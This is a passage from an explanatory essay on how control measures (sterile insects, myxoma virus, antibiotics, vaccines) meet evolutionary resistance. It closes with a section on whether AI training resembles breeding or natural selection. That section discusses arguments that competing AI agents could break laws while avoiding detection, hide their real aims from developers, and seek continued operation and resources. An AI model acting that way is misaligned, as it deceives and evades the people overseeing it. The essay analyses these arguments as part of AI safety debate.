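| 2 | 333,333 | 6 | 85.7% |
| 3 | 47,619 | 42 | 97.7% |
| 4 | 1,107 | 1,807 | 99.95% |
| 5 | fewer than 1 | | |

Releasing the same number of sterile males each time becomes more effective as the wild population shrinks, whereas a day of hunting removes fewer animals. The sterile males also seek out the females that people want to stop from breeding, so people don't have to find them.

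Population growth makes the task harder. If there are *r* sterile males for each wild one, a fraction 1/(1 + *r*) of females breed successfully, and the population shrinks only if *r* is greater than λ − 1, which is the removal threshold in another form. If each successful female left five daughters, Knipling's two million males would be too few, and the population would rise to about 1.7 million females. People would need to release more than four million sterile males to shrink it.

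American researchers cleared screwworm flies from the island of Curaçao in 1954 and then took the campaign to the mainland. KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026) dates eradication from the United States to 1966, but flies continued to arrive from Mexico, and the United States had more than 90,000 cases in 1972. The two governments then worked together to push the fly south. By 2006 the campaign had reached eastern Panama, where the land is narrow enough for regular releases of sterile flies to form a barrier.

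The barrier held for most of the next two decades. Flies got past it at least once, causing an outbreak in the Florida Keys that officials had ended by 2017, according to The Fence Post's *HHS and USDA confirm singular traveler-associated new world screwworm case* (2025). In 2023 cases surged in Panama and the fly began to move north through Central America. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization blames increased animal movement, illegal livestock trade, environmental pressures and gaps in surveillance.

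Fox 7 Austin's *U.S. New World Screwworm cases rise to 20 as Texas outbreak expands* (2026) reports that Mexico had more than 29,000 cases of New World screwworm between November 2024 and June 2026. The first case in the current US outbreak was in a three-week-old calf in Zavala County, Texas, on 3 June 2026. Detections fell sharply in August and September, then rose again. KEDT's *New World screwworm cases surge to 79* (2026) reported that total at the start of November. By 29 November the total was 191 across Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, including 104 cases recorded that month. Two of the infested animals were wild elk, which ranchers cannot round up and treat.

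The programme's success had made it easier to cut. A factory in southern Mexico that could once produce about 500 million sterile flies a week had closed about a decade before the outbreak. The remaining factory, in Panama, had perhaps a fifth of that capacity. That was ample for a narrow barrier but far too little for Mexico and Central America, because the number of sterile flies needed rises with the number of wild ones. In 2025 the US government announced plans for a new factory in the United States and a campaign to push the fly back to Panama.

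Releasing sterile insects could in principle select for females that avoid factory-bred males, and Japanese researchers reported signs of this in melon flies on Okinawa. The screwworm could have returned without any such change, because it had survived in South America throughout and the countries to the north were free of it only as long as people maintained the barrier.

### Rabbits and myxoma virus

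Australia used a virus to control its rabbits, and the virus could itself evolve. By 1950 the country had about 600 million rabbits. Scientists released myxoma virus, which causes little more than a skin growth in its natural host, a South American rabbit. In European rabbits it causes a deadly disease called myxomatosis. Mosquitoes carry the virus between animals on their mouthparts, and it spread across the rabbits' whole Australian range within five years.

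The original strain of myxoma virus killed an estimated 99.8 per cent of the rabbits it infected. The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues measured how deadly the virus was in the field by testing samples on laboratory rabbits, which gave them a constant standard. Within two years slightly milder strains had become dominant, even though people were still releasing the deadlier virus, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*. These strains killed 90 to 99 per cent of infected rabbits. Later field strains mostly killed between 60 and 95 per cent.

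Farmers wanted the virus to kill rabbits, but selection favoured the strains that spread best. Mosquitoes had little time to pick up the virus from a rabbit that died quickly, while a rabbit that lived longer with infected skin could pass it to many more of them. The mildest strains also did badly, because the rabbit's immune system could bring them under control, as *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* explains. The result was a virus of intermediate strength.

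The rabbits changed at the same time. In the early years, almost all the rabbits left to breed had survived infection or escaped it, so any inherited resistance spread fast. Fenner and Ian Marshall tested young wild rabbits from Lake Urana in New South Wales against a standard strain of the virus. The strain killed about 90 per cent of the rabbits tested before the population had been through repeated epidemics, and about 25 per cent of those tested after seven epidemics.

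This mattered to farmers because, if a rabbit population could grow fivefold in a year, the disease would have to kill more than 80 per cent of all the rabbits annually to reduce it. The first strain could do that if it reached most of them. A strain that killed 70 per cent of infected rabbits could not do it alone, even if it infected every rabbit. Rabbit numbers partly recovered in the following decades, though they stayed well below the 1950 level.

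For many years this was the standard example of a disease becoming milder as it adapts to a new host, but more recent work has complicated it. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* describes strains from the 1990s that caused a different disease in laboratory rabbits, a highly lethal collapse of the immune system. Some killed faster than the virus of 1950. The researchers think that once wild rabbits had become resistant enough to suppress a moderate virus, selection favoured one that did more to disable their defences.

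These tests used laboratory rabbits, which lacked the resistance that wild rabbits had evolved, so they do not show that myxomatosis became as deadly in the wild as it had been at first. The virus may have needed its increased virulence just to keep spreading. After a separate release in France in 1952, milder viruses and resistant rabbits also evolved across Europe. *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* found that the British viruses had evolved along different pathways from the Australian ones, which makes it less likely that the Australian outcome was a fluke.

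After myxomatosis became less effective, Australian scientists began testing a second virus, which causes rabbit haemorrhagic disease, in quarantine on Wardang Island off South Australia. In 1995 it escaped to the mainland, probably on flying insects, before anyone had approved its release. It killed most of the rabbits in some dry regions, but wild rabbits have since begun to evolve resistance to it too.

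## Why do bacteria overcome antibiotics when smallpox was eradicated?

Australia's rabbits took several years to evolve substantial resistance to myxoma virus. Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic during a single patient's treatment, because they reproduce much faster than rabbits and in far greater numbers. Yet the smallpox virus, which also multiplied quickly, never evolved resistance to the vaccine.

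### How resistance arises

Bacteria copy their DNA each time they divide, and a copying error occasionally protects a cell from a drug it has never been exposed to. Joshua and Esther Lederberg demonstrated this in 1952. They grew colonies of bacteria on a plate without antibiotic, pressed velvet against it, and used the velvet to stamp the same pattern onto plates containing streptomycin. Resistant colonies grew in the same positions on each copy. At those positions on the original plate, the Lederbergs found resistant cells that had never been exposed to the drug.

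A resistant bacterium may keep an antibiotic out, pump it back out, destroy it, or alter the molecule it attacks. Many antibiotics have only one target, so a single mutation that changes the target can make the drug useless, as *Multidrug-Resistant Sepsis* explains.

Bacteria also get resistance genes from each other. One cell can touch another and pass it a plasmid, a small loop of DNA separate from the chromosome. Viruses that infect bacteria also carry genes between them, and some bacteria pick up loose DNA from dead cells. In the 1950s Japanese doctors found dysentery bacteria that resisted four drugs at once, and researchers there soon showed that these bacteria and ordinary gut bacteria could pass resistance to all four drugs to each other. Many resistance genes are much older than medicine, because soil microbes were making antibiotics long before people were. Vanessa D'Costa and colleagues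 recovered such genes from 30,000-year-old permafrost (*Antibiotic resistance is ancient*, 2011).

Resistant cells are usually rare before treatment, partly because ordinary cells tend to outgrow them. Resistance often slows growth, since a pump that expels the drug uses energy and an altered drug target may work less well. An antibiotic removes the competition from ordinary cells. The patient's immune system may then clear the resistant cells, which is one reason most courses of antibiotics succeed. But the drug also reaches the harmless bacteria in the patient's gut, where resistant strains can multiply unnoticed and later pass on their resistance genes.

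### The arithmetic of one drug and two

Suppose, for illustration, that an infection has grown from a few cells to a billion (10⁹), and that one division in a hundred million (10⁸) produces a mutant resistant to drug A. Growing to a billion cells takes about a billion divisions, so the expected number of resistant mutants is

10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ = 10

The chance that there are no resistant mutants is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. The true number is often higher than ten, because a mutant that arises early leaves descendants. If drug A kills all the other bacteria and the ten survivors double every hour unchecked, they will number a billion again in about 27 hours.

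Now suppose that a doctor gives drug B at the same time, and that resistance to B is equally rare and needs a separate mutation. The expected number of bacteria that resist both drugs is

10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁷

Only about one such patient in ten million would have even a single bacterium that could survive the combination.

Suppose the doctor instead gives A alone and switches to B when A fails. By then the mutants that resist A have grown to a billion, and about ten of those also resist B. Almost every patient whose immune system did not clear the bacteria would end up with an infection that resists both drugs.

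Bacteria can be exposed to only one drug at a time even when a doctor prescribes two. The pharmacy may run out of one, or the patient may stop taking one because of its side effects. One drug may also stay in the body longer than the other, or reach parts of the lung that the other does not.

Resistance to the two drugs may also not be independent. One pump can expel both drugs, and one plasmid can carry both resistance genes. If a single event that occurs once in 10⁸ divisions gave resistance to both, the expected number of survivors would again be ten. The patient may also have caught a strain that already resists A, which leaves only B to treat it. Some bacteria can survive without any resistance gene by lying dormant, because many antibiotics kill only growing cells. Doctors then have to extend the treatment, which gives patients more time to miss doses.

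### Resistance since penicillin

Scientists knew about penicillin resistance before they treated anyone with purified penicillin. In December 1940 Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain, two of the Oxford scientists developing the drug, reported that some bacteria made an enzyme that destroyed it. Their team treated its first patient about two months later.

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance in his 1945 Nobel lecture. He imagined a man who treats his own sore throat with too little penicillin. The man's streptococci become resistant and infect his wife, who dies because the drug no longer works. But the streptococcus that causes most bacterial sore throats is still susceptible to penicillin more than 80 years later, and nobody is sure why.

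Other bacteria did become resistant. *Staphylococcus aureus* lives on skin and in noses and can infect wounds and blood. Within six years of penicillin's introduction, most samples from British hospitals were resistant (Kennedy and Read, 2017, *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*). Many of these infections came from strains that already made the enzyme that breaks down penicillin and spread from patient to patient. Underdosing, which worried Fleming, was therefore only part of the problem, since even a correct dose favoured resistant strains by killing the ordinary ones.

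The time between a drug's introduction and the first resistance to it has varied a good deal. The dates below come from a timeline in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's 2013 report *Antibiotic Resistance Threats in the United States*.

| Drug | Introduced | First resistance listed | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetracycline | 1950 | 1959 (*Shigella*) | 9 |
| Erythromycin | 1953 | 1968 (*Streptococcus*) | 15 |
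| Methicillin | 1960 | 1962 (*Staphylococcus*) | 2 |
| Gentamicin | 1967 | 1979 (*Enterococcus*) | 12 |
| Vancomycin | 1972 | 1988 (*Enterococcus*) | 16 |
| Linezolid | 2000 | 2001 (*Staphylococcus*) | 1 |
| Ceftaroline | 2010 | 2011 (*Staphylococcus*) | 1 |

These gaps are rough. The same agency's 2019 report dates vancomycin to 1958, which would make its gap 30 years. A first report of resistance also concerns only one kind of bacterium, and doctors still use vancomycin and linezolid against many infections. *Changing Priorities in Vaccinology* therefore overstates the problem when it claims that selection will eventually make every antibiotic useless. It has better support for its argument that a steady supply of new drugs kept medicine ahead of resistance until the 1970s, and that the supply has been shrinking since.

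### How many people die from resistance?

Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* that 1.14 million fewer people would have died in 2021 if the usual drugs could have treated every resistant infection. If the people with resistant infections had not been infected at all, 4.71 million fewer would have died.

The first figure measures the harm that resistance adds, and the second figure includes it. The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026) mistakenly treats them as separate, reporting more than a million deaths and a link to 4.7 million "others". Both figures come from statistical models that also cover countries with no data, so they are less certain than a count of death certificates would be.

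Bacterial infections killed about 8.9 million people in 2019, and resistance caused 1.27 million of those deaths, or 14 per cent, according to an earlier estimate that Naghavi and colleagues cite. The other 86 per cent would have died even if their bacteria had been susceptible to antibiotics. Many of them probably received treatment too late or not at all.

Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from antibiotic resistance fell by more than half among children under five but rose by over 80 per cent among people aged 70 and older. Naghavi and colleagues attribute the fall among children to preventing infections. Bacteria did not become easier to treat. Deaths caused by methicillin resistance in *Staphylococcus aureus*, for example, more than doubled, from 57,200 to 130,000 a year.

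The World Health Organization (WHO) tracks resistance in its *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025), which draws on more than 23 million confirmed infections. In 2023, 104 countries reported data. One in six of that year's infections was resistant, according to PAHO's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025). NDTV's *World AMR Awareness Week* (2026) puts the share at about one in three in South-East Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose in over 40 per cent, or at least seven, of the 16 combinations of bacterium and drug for which WHO tracked trends.

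Laboratories may test patients more often when a first treatment has failed, which would make resistance look more common than it is. Poor countries also test less, and only 36 per cent of countries have a national laboratory that can test for everything WHO monitors. As of November 2026, the 2023 global figures were still the latest.

Nobody has directly counted the deaths that antibiotics prevent, since doctors cannot withhold the drugs to find out, but older records give some idea. Robert Austrian and Jerome Gold (1964) found that about four in five patients with pneumonia and bacteria in the blood died without specific treatment, compared with fewer than one in five treated with penicillin.

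Forecasts also suggest that antibiotics as a whole are still very useful, although bacteria have made many individual drugs less reliable. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that better care of severe infections and better access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. WHO expects resistance to cause about 39 million deaths over roughly the same period. The larger figure includes benefits from hospital care other than drugs but leaves out the lives that antibiotics already save.

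### Combinations against tuberculosis and HIV

Doctors began to combine tuberculosis drugs after finding that one was not enough. In 1948 Britain's Medical Research Council published a trial of streptomycin, the first effective drug against the disease. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients who received it had died, compared with 14 of the 52 who had only bed rest. But the bacteria had become resistant in most of the treated patients the researchers tested, and after five years the two groups' death rates were much closer. When a second trial added another drug, para-aminosalicylic acid, the share of patients with streptomycin-resistant bacteria fell from about two-thirds to about a tenth.

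Patients with ordinary tuberculosis now usually take four drugs for two months, then two of them for four more months, and most who finish the course recover. But about 400,000 people a year develop tuberculosis that resists rifampicin, one of the main drugs. Many of them caught the resistant strain from someone else and have never missed a dose themselves.

HIV is a harder test of combination therapy. An untreated patient produces around ten billion new virus particles a day, and the virus makes so many copying errors that every possible single mutation probably arises daily. Zidovudine, the first HIV drug, soon lost much of its effect when patients took it alone. Since 1996 the usual treatment has combined three drugs. A patient who takes them reliably can suppress the virus for decades, because a virus that hardly reproduces has little chance to mutate. The drugs do not cure the infection,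 because HIV stays dormant in long-lived cells and usually returns within weeks if the patient stops treatment.

### Why vaccines meet less resistance

Most vaccines have kept working for decades without the same problem. Kennedy and Read, biologists at Pennsylvania State University, argue that this is because vaccines act earlier than drugs and on more targets.

Doctors usually prescribe a drug once a patient is ill. By then the microbes are numerous, include many mutants and may already be spreading to other people. A vaccinated person's immune system can act when there are only a few microbes. In monkeys, vaccination reduced the amount of measles virus at least a thousandfold. In the earlier example, a thousandfold reduction would leave a million bacteria and lower the expected number of resistant mutants from ten to 0.01. Acting early also makes partial resistance less useful, because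 a variant that survives slightly longer than the others has no advantage if it still never becomes numerous enough to infect someone else.

Vaccines also resemble a combination of drugs, but with many more components. After a tetanus booster, a healthy person may have about 100 different antibodies against the tetanus toxin, and the set differs from person to person. A microbe would have to change at many sites to escape them all, and a variant that escaped one person's antibodies would have less of an advantage in the next person.

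Some evidence comes from changing one of these factors while keeping the microbe the same. In the laboratory, measles virus and poliovirus can readily escape a single antibody, but neither has escaped its vaccine. Zidovudine alone usually leads to resistance in people who already have HIV, but when health workers took it just after exposure to infected blood, it reduced their risk of infection fivefold. This suggests that timing matters, although the result comes from a case-control study rather than a randomised trial, and the study measured infections rather than resistance.

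Kennedy and Read also reject the idea that bacteria are simply better than viruses at evolving resistance. Influenza, herpes, hepatitis C and HIV have all become resistant to antiviral drugs, while several bacteria have not become resistant to the vaccines against them.

The exceptions mostly fit the argument. Two generations of vaccine against Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens, lacked the advantage of acting early. They kept birds healthy but let the virus multiply and spread, and it evolved and undermined both vaccines. Four lineages of *Yersinia ruckeri*, a bacterium that infects farmed salmon and trout, independently escaped vaccination despite the advantage of multiple targets. Each did so through a single mutation that disrupted the same pathway and removed several features at once.

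Three human vaccines have also met resistance:

- The hepatitis B vaccine depends almost entirely on immunity to one site of nine amino acids, which single mutations can change.
- One type of pneumococcus, a common cause of pneumonia, escaped its vaccine by exchanging DNA with a type that the vaccine did not cover, which changed its outer coat.
- Newer whooping cough vaccines contain few of the bacterium's proteins and may not stop it from infecting people or spreading. Bacteria that lack pertactin, one of those proteins, have become more common in several countries, especially among vaccinated patients.

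Resistance did not make these vaccines worthless, and hepatitis B vaccination still prevents a great deal of disease.

The argument is persuasive, but Kennedy and Read developed it after they knew which vaccines had met resistance. They also exclude cases in which a vaccine suppresses some types of a microbe and types it never covered replace them. Excluding these cases is reasonable for explaining resistance, but a patient with a replacement type is no better off. The vaccines in use may also be a biased sample. HIV's great variability is one reason nobody has produced an effective vaccine against it, and a vaccine that never reaches patients is not counted as one that met resistance.

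COVID-19 tested the argument on a new disease. Kennedy and Read (2020), in *Monitor for COVID-19 vaccine resistance evolution during clinical trials*, urged developers to check samples from their trials for signs that the virus might evolve resistance. The first vaccines mostly targeted a single protein, and vaccinated people could still catch and pass on the virus. In late 2021 the Omicron variant escaped much of their protection against infection, though protection against severe illness held up better. This fits the theory, but immunity from earlier infections would also have favoured Omicron.

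### What made smallpox and rinderpest eradicable

Kennedy and Read say that people could eradicate smallpox because no strain able to spread between vaccinated people ever emerged. That was necessary but not sufficient, since no such strain of measles has emerged either, and measles still kills roughly 100,000 people a year.

Part of the difference is how easily each disease spreads. If one case infects R₀ others in a population with no immunity, the disease declines once the immune share of the population is greater than

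1 − 1/R₀

To stop a disease from spreading, a minimum share of people must be immune, just as a minimum share of an invasive species must be removed to shrink its population. The share depends on R₀, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. For smallpox, R₀ was around 5, so about 80 per cent of people had to be immune. For measles it is often 15 or more, which raises the threshold to at least 93 per cent.

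Smallpox was also unusually easy to find, because it infected only humans and nearly everyone who caught it developed a distinctive rash. People were most infectious after they became visibly ill, so health workers could isolate patients and vaccinate their contacts, a method called ring vaccination. Vaccination could still protect someone in the first few days after exposure. A single dose gave years of protection, and the freeze-dried vaccine survived hot climates.

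In 1967, when WHO intensified its campaign, smallpox was infecting perhaps 10 to 15 million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. The virus killed one more person the next year, after escaping from a laboratory in Birmingham, England. WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

Rinderpest, a cattle disease caused by a relative of measles virus, is the only other disease that people have eradicated. In the 1890s it killed most of the cattle in large parts of Africa and caused famines. A vaccine that gave lifelong immunity was available by the 1960s, and an international campaign nearly cleared the disease from Africa in the following decade. Governments then relaxed vaccination and surveillance, and rinderpest spread widely again in the early 1980s. A later version of the vaccine lasted for weeks without refrigeration, so local animal health workers could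 carry it to remote herds. Wild buffalo could catch rinderpest, but it did not persist in them for long without cattle. The last known outbreak was in Kenya in 2001, and international authorities declared the disease eradicated in 2011.

Common bacteria have few of the features that made these diseases vulnerable.

| | Smallpox | Rinderpest | Polio | *Staphylococcus aureus* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
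| Can it persist in other hosts? | No | Not for long | No | Yes |
| Is infection easy to see? | Nearly always | Usually | Rarely | No; around 30% of people carry it in the nose, mostly without illness |
| Is there an effective vaccine? | Yes, one dose | Yes, one dose | Yes, several doses | No |

Doctors also usually use antibiotics to cure patients rather than to eradicate a species. Eradicating many bacteria, such as the *E. coli* that live in every healthy gut, would be neither possible nor desirable.

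### Polio in 2026

The polio campaign began in 1988 and has cut the number of children the disease paralyses each year by about 99 per cent. Two of the three types of wild poliovirus are extinct outside laboratories. The third survives in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where eliminating the last cases has proved very difficult. WHO (2026) reports 6 cases worldwide in 2021, 99 in 2024 and 52 in 2025.

There have already been more polio cases in 2026 than in all of 2025. Afghanistan had 42 by 23 October, twice its total for 2025 (Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026)). Afghan health authorities blame the return of large numbers of refugees from Pakistan. Pakistan had 12 cases by 4 December, down from 31 the year before (Arab News' *Pakistan confirms 12th polio case of 2026 ahead of nationwide vaccination drive* (2026)). The campaign aimed to stop transmission of the wild virus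 in 2026 (WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026)) and has almost certainly missed that target.

Polio is much harder to find than smallpox because only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis. By the time a child is paralysed, many others may have caught the virus and passed it on. Children also need several doses of vaccine, so health workers must keep returning to places that may be dangerous. In Pakistan's Bannu district, insecurity has kept vaccinators away from some children. Militants have attacked vaccination teams and spread the false claim that the vaccine causes infertility. In November 2026, suspected militants killed two police officers guarding a team.

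The oral polio vaccine can also cause outbreaks, because it contains weakened live virus that a vaccinated child can pass on. This can immunise other children, but where too few are vaccinated, the virus may circulate long enough to evolve and regain its ability to paralyse. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative had reported 130 cases from such strains by 26 August 2026, compared with 22 from wild virus (GPEI (2026)). Vaccination still protects children against these strains, so this is not vaccine resistance.

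### When a control measure breeds resistance

A measure that leaves some of its target alive, when used widely against something that reproduces fast, favours whatever can escape it. Examples include antibiotics and HIV drugs given alone, and the myxoma virus released against rabbits. Polio vaccination also leaves some of its target alive, but it has not produced a virus that escapes the vaccine, because the survivors survive for a different reason.

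Wild poliovirus persists mainly in children whom vaccinators did not reach, and it needs no new mutation to infect them. The vaccine still works when vaccinators do get to a district. In contrast, the bacteria that survive an antibiotic include some with a heritable difference that protects them, so repeating the treatment works less well. If a treatment misses some of its target at random, the population can recover, but this does not make the treatment less effective.

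The dose also affects whether resistance spreads. A very weak dose of an antibiotic gives resistant bacteria little advantage because ordinary cells also survive, while a dose strong enough to kill every cell leaves none to evolve. Doses in between can be the most dangerous because they kill the ordinary cells that compete with the resistant ones but leave the resistant ones alive. More treatment is not always safer, however, because a longer course also exposes more of the patient's harmless bacteria to the drug.

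Using a drug widely gives bacteria more chances to evolve resistance and a greater advantage when they do. Kennedy and Read describe how doctors could reduce this advantage by using different drugs in different patients, so that a strain resistant to one drug benefits in only some of the people it infects.

People can sometimes reverse resistance by withdrawing the drug. Malawi stopped using chloroquine as its standard malaria treatment in 1993 because the drug failed so often. James Kublin and colleagues (2003) found that the share of parasites with the main resistance mutation fell from 85 per cent in 1992 to 13 per cent in 2000. In a later trial, chloroquine cured nearly every patient.

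Withdrawing sulphonamides, an early class of antibacterial drug, did not reduce resistance to them in Britain. Virve Enne and colleagues (2001) reported that prescriptions fell by about 97 per cent during the 1990s, but the share of resistant *E. coli* in their samples rose slightly, from 40 to 46 per cent. The resistance genes often shared a plasmid with genes for resistance to other drugs that doctors were still prescribing.

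## Is training an AI system more like breeding an animal or like natural selection?

Antibiotics favour resistant bacteria even though no doctor wants them. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between AI developers could favour dangerous systems in much the same way, whatever the developers intend. His critics answer that developers choose which systems to keep, as breeders choose animals. If the critics are right, animal breeding may be a better guide to AI than antibiotic resistance.

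### Would competition favour selfish systems?

Hendrycks starts from Lewontin's three conditions for evolution. As Boudry and Friederich summarise his argument, AI development meets them because there are many AI systems, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. He also claims that natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour, and that competition will make selection a dominant force in AI development, since companies and armed forces that hold back will lose ground to rivals that don't.

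He uses "selfish" to describe behaviour that helps a system spread its own information at the expense of others, intentionally or not. Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they will tend to get better results, and other companies will copy them. Managers who have gone months without needing to correct an agent will also check it less and give it larger, vaguer tasks.

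Natural selection can favour cooperation between animals that are related or likely to return favours. Hendrycks doubts that either kinship or reciprocity would protect humans from much more capable AI systems. He also expects AI generations to be very short, which would leave people little time to react. In *Evolutionary Pressures*, part of his later textbook AI Safety Book, he presents selfish AI as the default result of these pressures, but he doesn't think it is inevitable. He suggests designing AI motivations carefully, constraining what systems can do and building institutions that reward cooperation.

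The argument depends on how much an unscrupulous AI agent gains overall. Suppose that one agent in 100 is unscrupulous, and that this type gains 5 per cent on the others each time companies replace their agents. It will be in the majority after about 94 rounds of replacement. If it also loses 6 per cent a round through fines and lost customers, it will become rarer instead. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so they cannot determine which type becomes more common.

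### The case for calling AI domesticated

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He counts anything that meets the conditions, including dog breeding, as natural selection when he argues that it applies to AI. But his examples of natural selection producing selfishness come from blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Hendrycks says the difference has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree, but reply that it matters a great deal for predicting whether AI systems will be selfish.

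They also think AI development is far from a typical case of natural selection. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so it is unclear where random variation would come from. Engineers can redesign a whole system at once, while natural selection mostly works through small changes. Companies borrow each other's ideas, which mixes their systems' lines of descent, much as gene exchange does in bacteria. Most importantly, engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it.

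Domestication is usually defined by human control of reproduction, and today's AI systems easily meet that test. People at OpenAI decided to build and release both GPT-4 and GPT-5, whereas in natural selection GPT-4 would have competed in the wild and left GPT-5 as its offspring. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to try to remove systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking, which would select against those traits.

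Boudry repeated the argument for a wider audience in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). He was responding to the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who are more worried than he is about AI that evolves. They similarly distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment that no one controls.

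A domesticated AI system can still be dangerous, like a guard dog bred for ferocity, because the test for domestication is who does the choosing, regardless of whether they choose well. Boudry and Friederich give the example of an army that keeps developing whichever AI weapons kill most effectively.

Competition could also push developers to choose badly. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demand it. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of the legal settlements that followed the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, which had exposed serious failures in its security. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because air crashes are hard to hide and kill the airline's own customers, whereas an AI system may harm people who never bought it without anyone noticing for some time.

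Boudry and Friederich concede two other differences. AI has so many uses that regulators cannot list everything that might go wrong, and developers do not understand how their systems work inside. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also make the second point, and argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that dog breeders did the same for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That is true, but selecting for visible traits also produced bulldogs that struggle to breathe.

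An AI system that understood what its developers were selecting for might hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich say that this threatens to make the evolutionary argument for dangerous AI circular, because a system would already need to be selfish to have a reason to hide. Selfishness produced by natural selection would also have to build up over many generations without the designers responding. This is a good answer to Hendrycks, but selfish aims might first arise in some other way. The best-known suggestion is instrumental convergence, the idea that staying in operation and acquiring resources would help a system achieve almost any goal. Boudry and Friederich leave this outside the scope of their paper, so they answer the evolutionary argument but not the general argument for dangerous AI.

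### What gradient descent does

Developers produce most of an AI model's abilities by gradient descent, which repeatedly measures the model's errors and adjusts it to reduce them. This process changes a single model rather than choosing between rival versions.

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Large models have billions of them, but one is enough to show the method. Suppose a model multiplies its input by *w*, and the correct output for an input of 2 is 6. If *w* starts at 1, the model outputs 2. The squared error is (2 − 6)², or 16.

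Calculus gives the slope of this error, which is how fast it changes as *w* changes. Here the slope is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2, or −16. The minus sign means that raising *w* would reduce the error. The update rule is

new *w* = old *w* − (step size × slope)

With a step size of 0.05, *w* rises from 1 to 1.8. The model's output is now 3.6, and the squared error falls to 5.76. The next step takes *w* to 2.28, and further steps bring it ever closer to 3, the value that gives the right answer.

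Each update in training a large model adjusts all its parameters at once. In the first phase, a language model predicts the next piece of a text, and the updates reduce its error, which is larger when the model gave less probability to the piece that actually came next. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives scores, and the updates make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

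| | Natural selection | Breeding | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies? | Inherited traits across a population | Inherited traits across a population | The parameters of one model |
| Who sets the criterion? | Nobody | The breeder | The developers, through their choice of data and scoring |
| How fine is the correction? | Some individuals leave more offspring | The breeder accepts or rejects whole animals | Each update adjusts every parameter separately |
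| How many rounds does it take? | Often hundreds or thousands of generations | Six generations for the first "elite" foxes | Often hundreds of thousands of updates, over weeks or months |

Gradient descent adjusts an AI system far more finely than selective breeding adjusts an animal. When Belyaev's group bred from the tamest 5 per cent of male foxes, choosing one fox out of 20 provided at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits of information, for the whole genome. That is roughly as much as four yes-or-no answers. Gradient descent calculates a separate slope for every parameter at each step, although many of these slopes are noisy or redundant.

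Pope (2023) concludes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the evolution of human abilities is a poor guide to how AI abilities will grow. The animals of one generation take many billions of learning steps during their lives but lose the results when they die, and differences in reproduction then shift the balance of traits only slightly. A model in training keeps the results of each update, so its training is more like an animal's learning than like the evolution of its species.

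During a training run no model reproduces or dies, so "generation" is only a loose term for an update. Something closer to breeding happens between runs, when developers test several versions of a model, discard most of them and build on the best. In *The Resource Frame*, the engineer Eric Drexler lists parameters, model designs, training procedures and data as the things developers select. Customers then choose between finished products. Hendrycks's argument is most plausible at this last stage, where no single person sets the criterion, and least plausible within a training run.

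### Contraception and the argument from human evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also draw on evolution in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but they are less concerned with selfishness than with whether developers can predict what an AI system will care about. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and it gave them tastes, such as a liking for sugar and sex, that led to survival and reproduction at the time. People later invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraceptives, which satisfy those tastes without supplying energy or leading to children. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AI systems preferences that are as hard to predict as these human tastes were.

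The philosopher William MacAskill objected that AI developers have advantages that evolution lacked. Developers can watch a model in many deliberately varied situations, correct it in detail, look at some of its internal workings and train it not to seek power. Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, replied that MacAskill had treated the comparison with evolution as the book's whole argument. Gillen thinks the comparison shows only that the link between training and preferences is complicated. The book's much stronger conclusion needs further premises, such as that developers will struggle to find and fix the resulting problems, and that some will appear only after AI systems have reflected on their goals or built other AI systems.

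Gillen's version is easier to defend, but it relies less on human evolution. Most of the disagreement is then about how well developers can find and fix problems, and the history of human tastes cannot resolve that.

Other critics think Yudkowsky and Soares chose the wrong comparison. Before the book appeared, the AI researcher Paul Christiano had argued that training is more like animal breeding than natural selection. He thought that if people had bred humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, those humans would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. But he thought the method might still fail at abilities far beyond the human level.

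An essay on LessWrong, a forum that often discusses AI risk, develops this comparison in reply to the book. Its author argues that people selected dogs to behave well in the environments where people kept them, not to reproduce in every possible environment. AI developers similarly choose the texts a model learns from, the tasks it practises and the behaviour they reward. The author therefore thinks dogs' behaviour towards people is a more useful test than humans' failure to maximise their descendants, and considers the result fairly encouraging.

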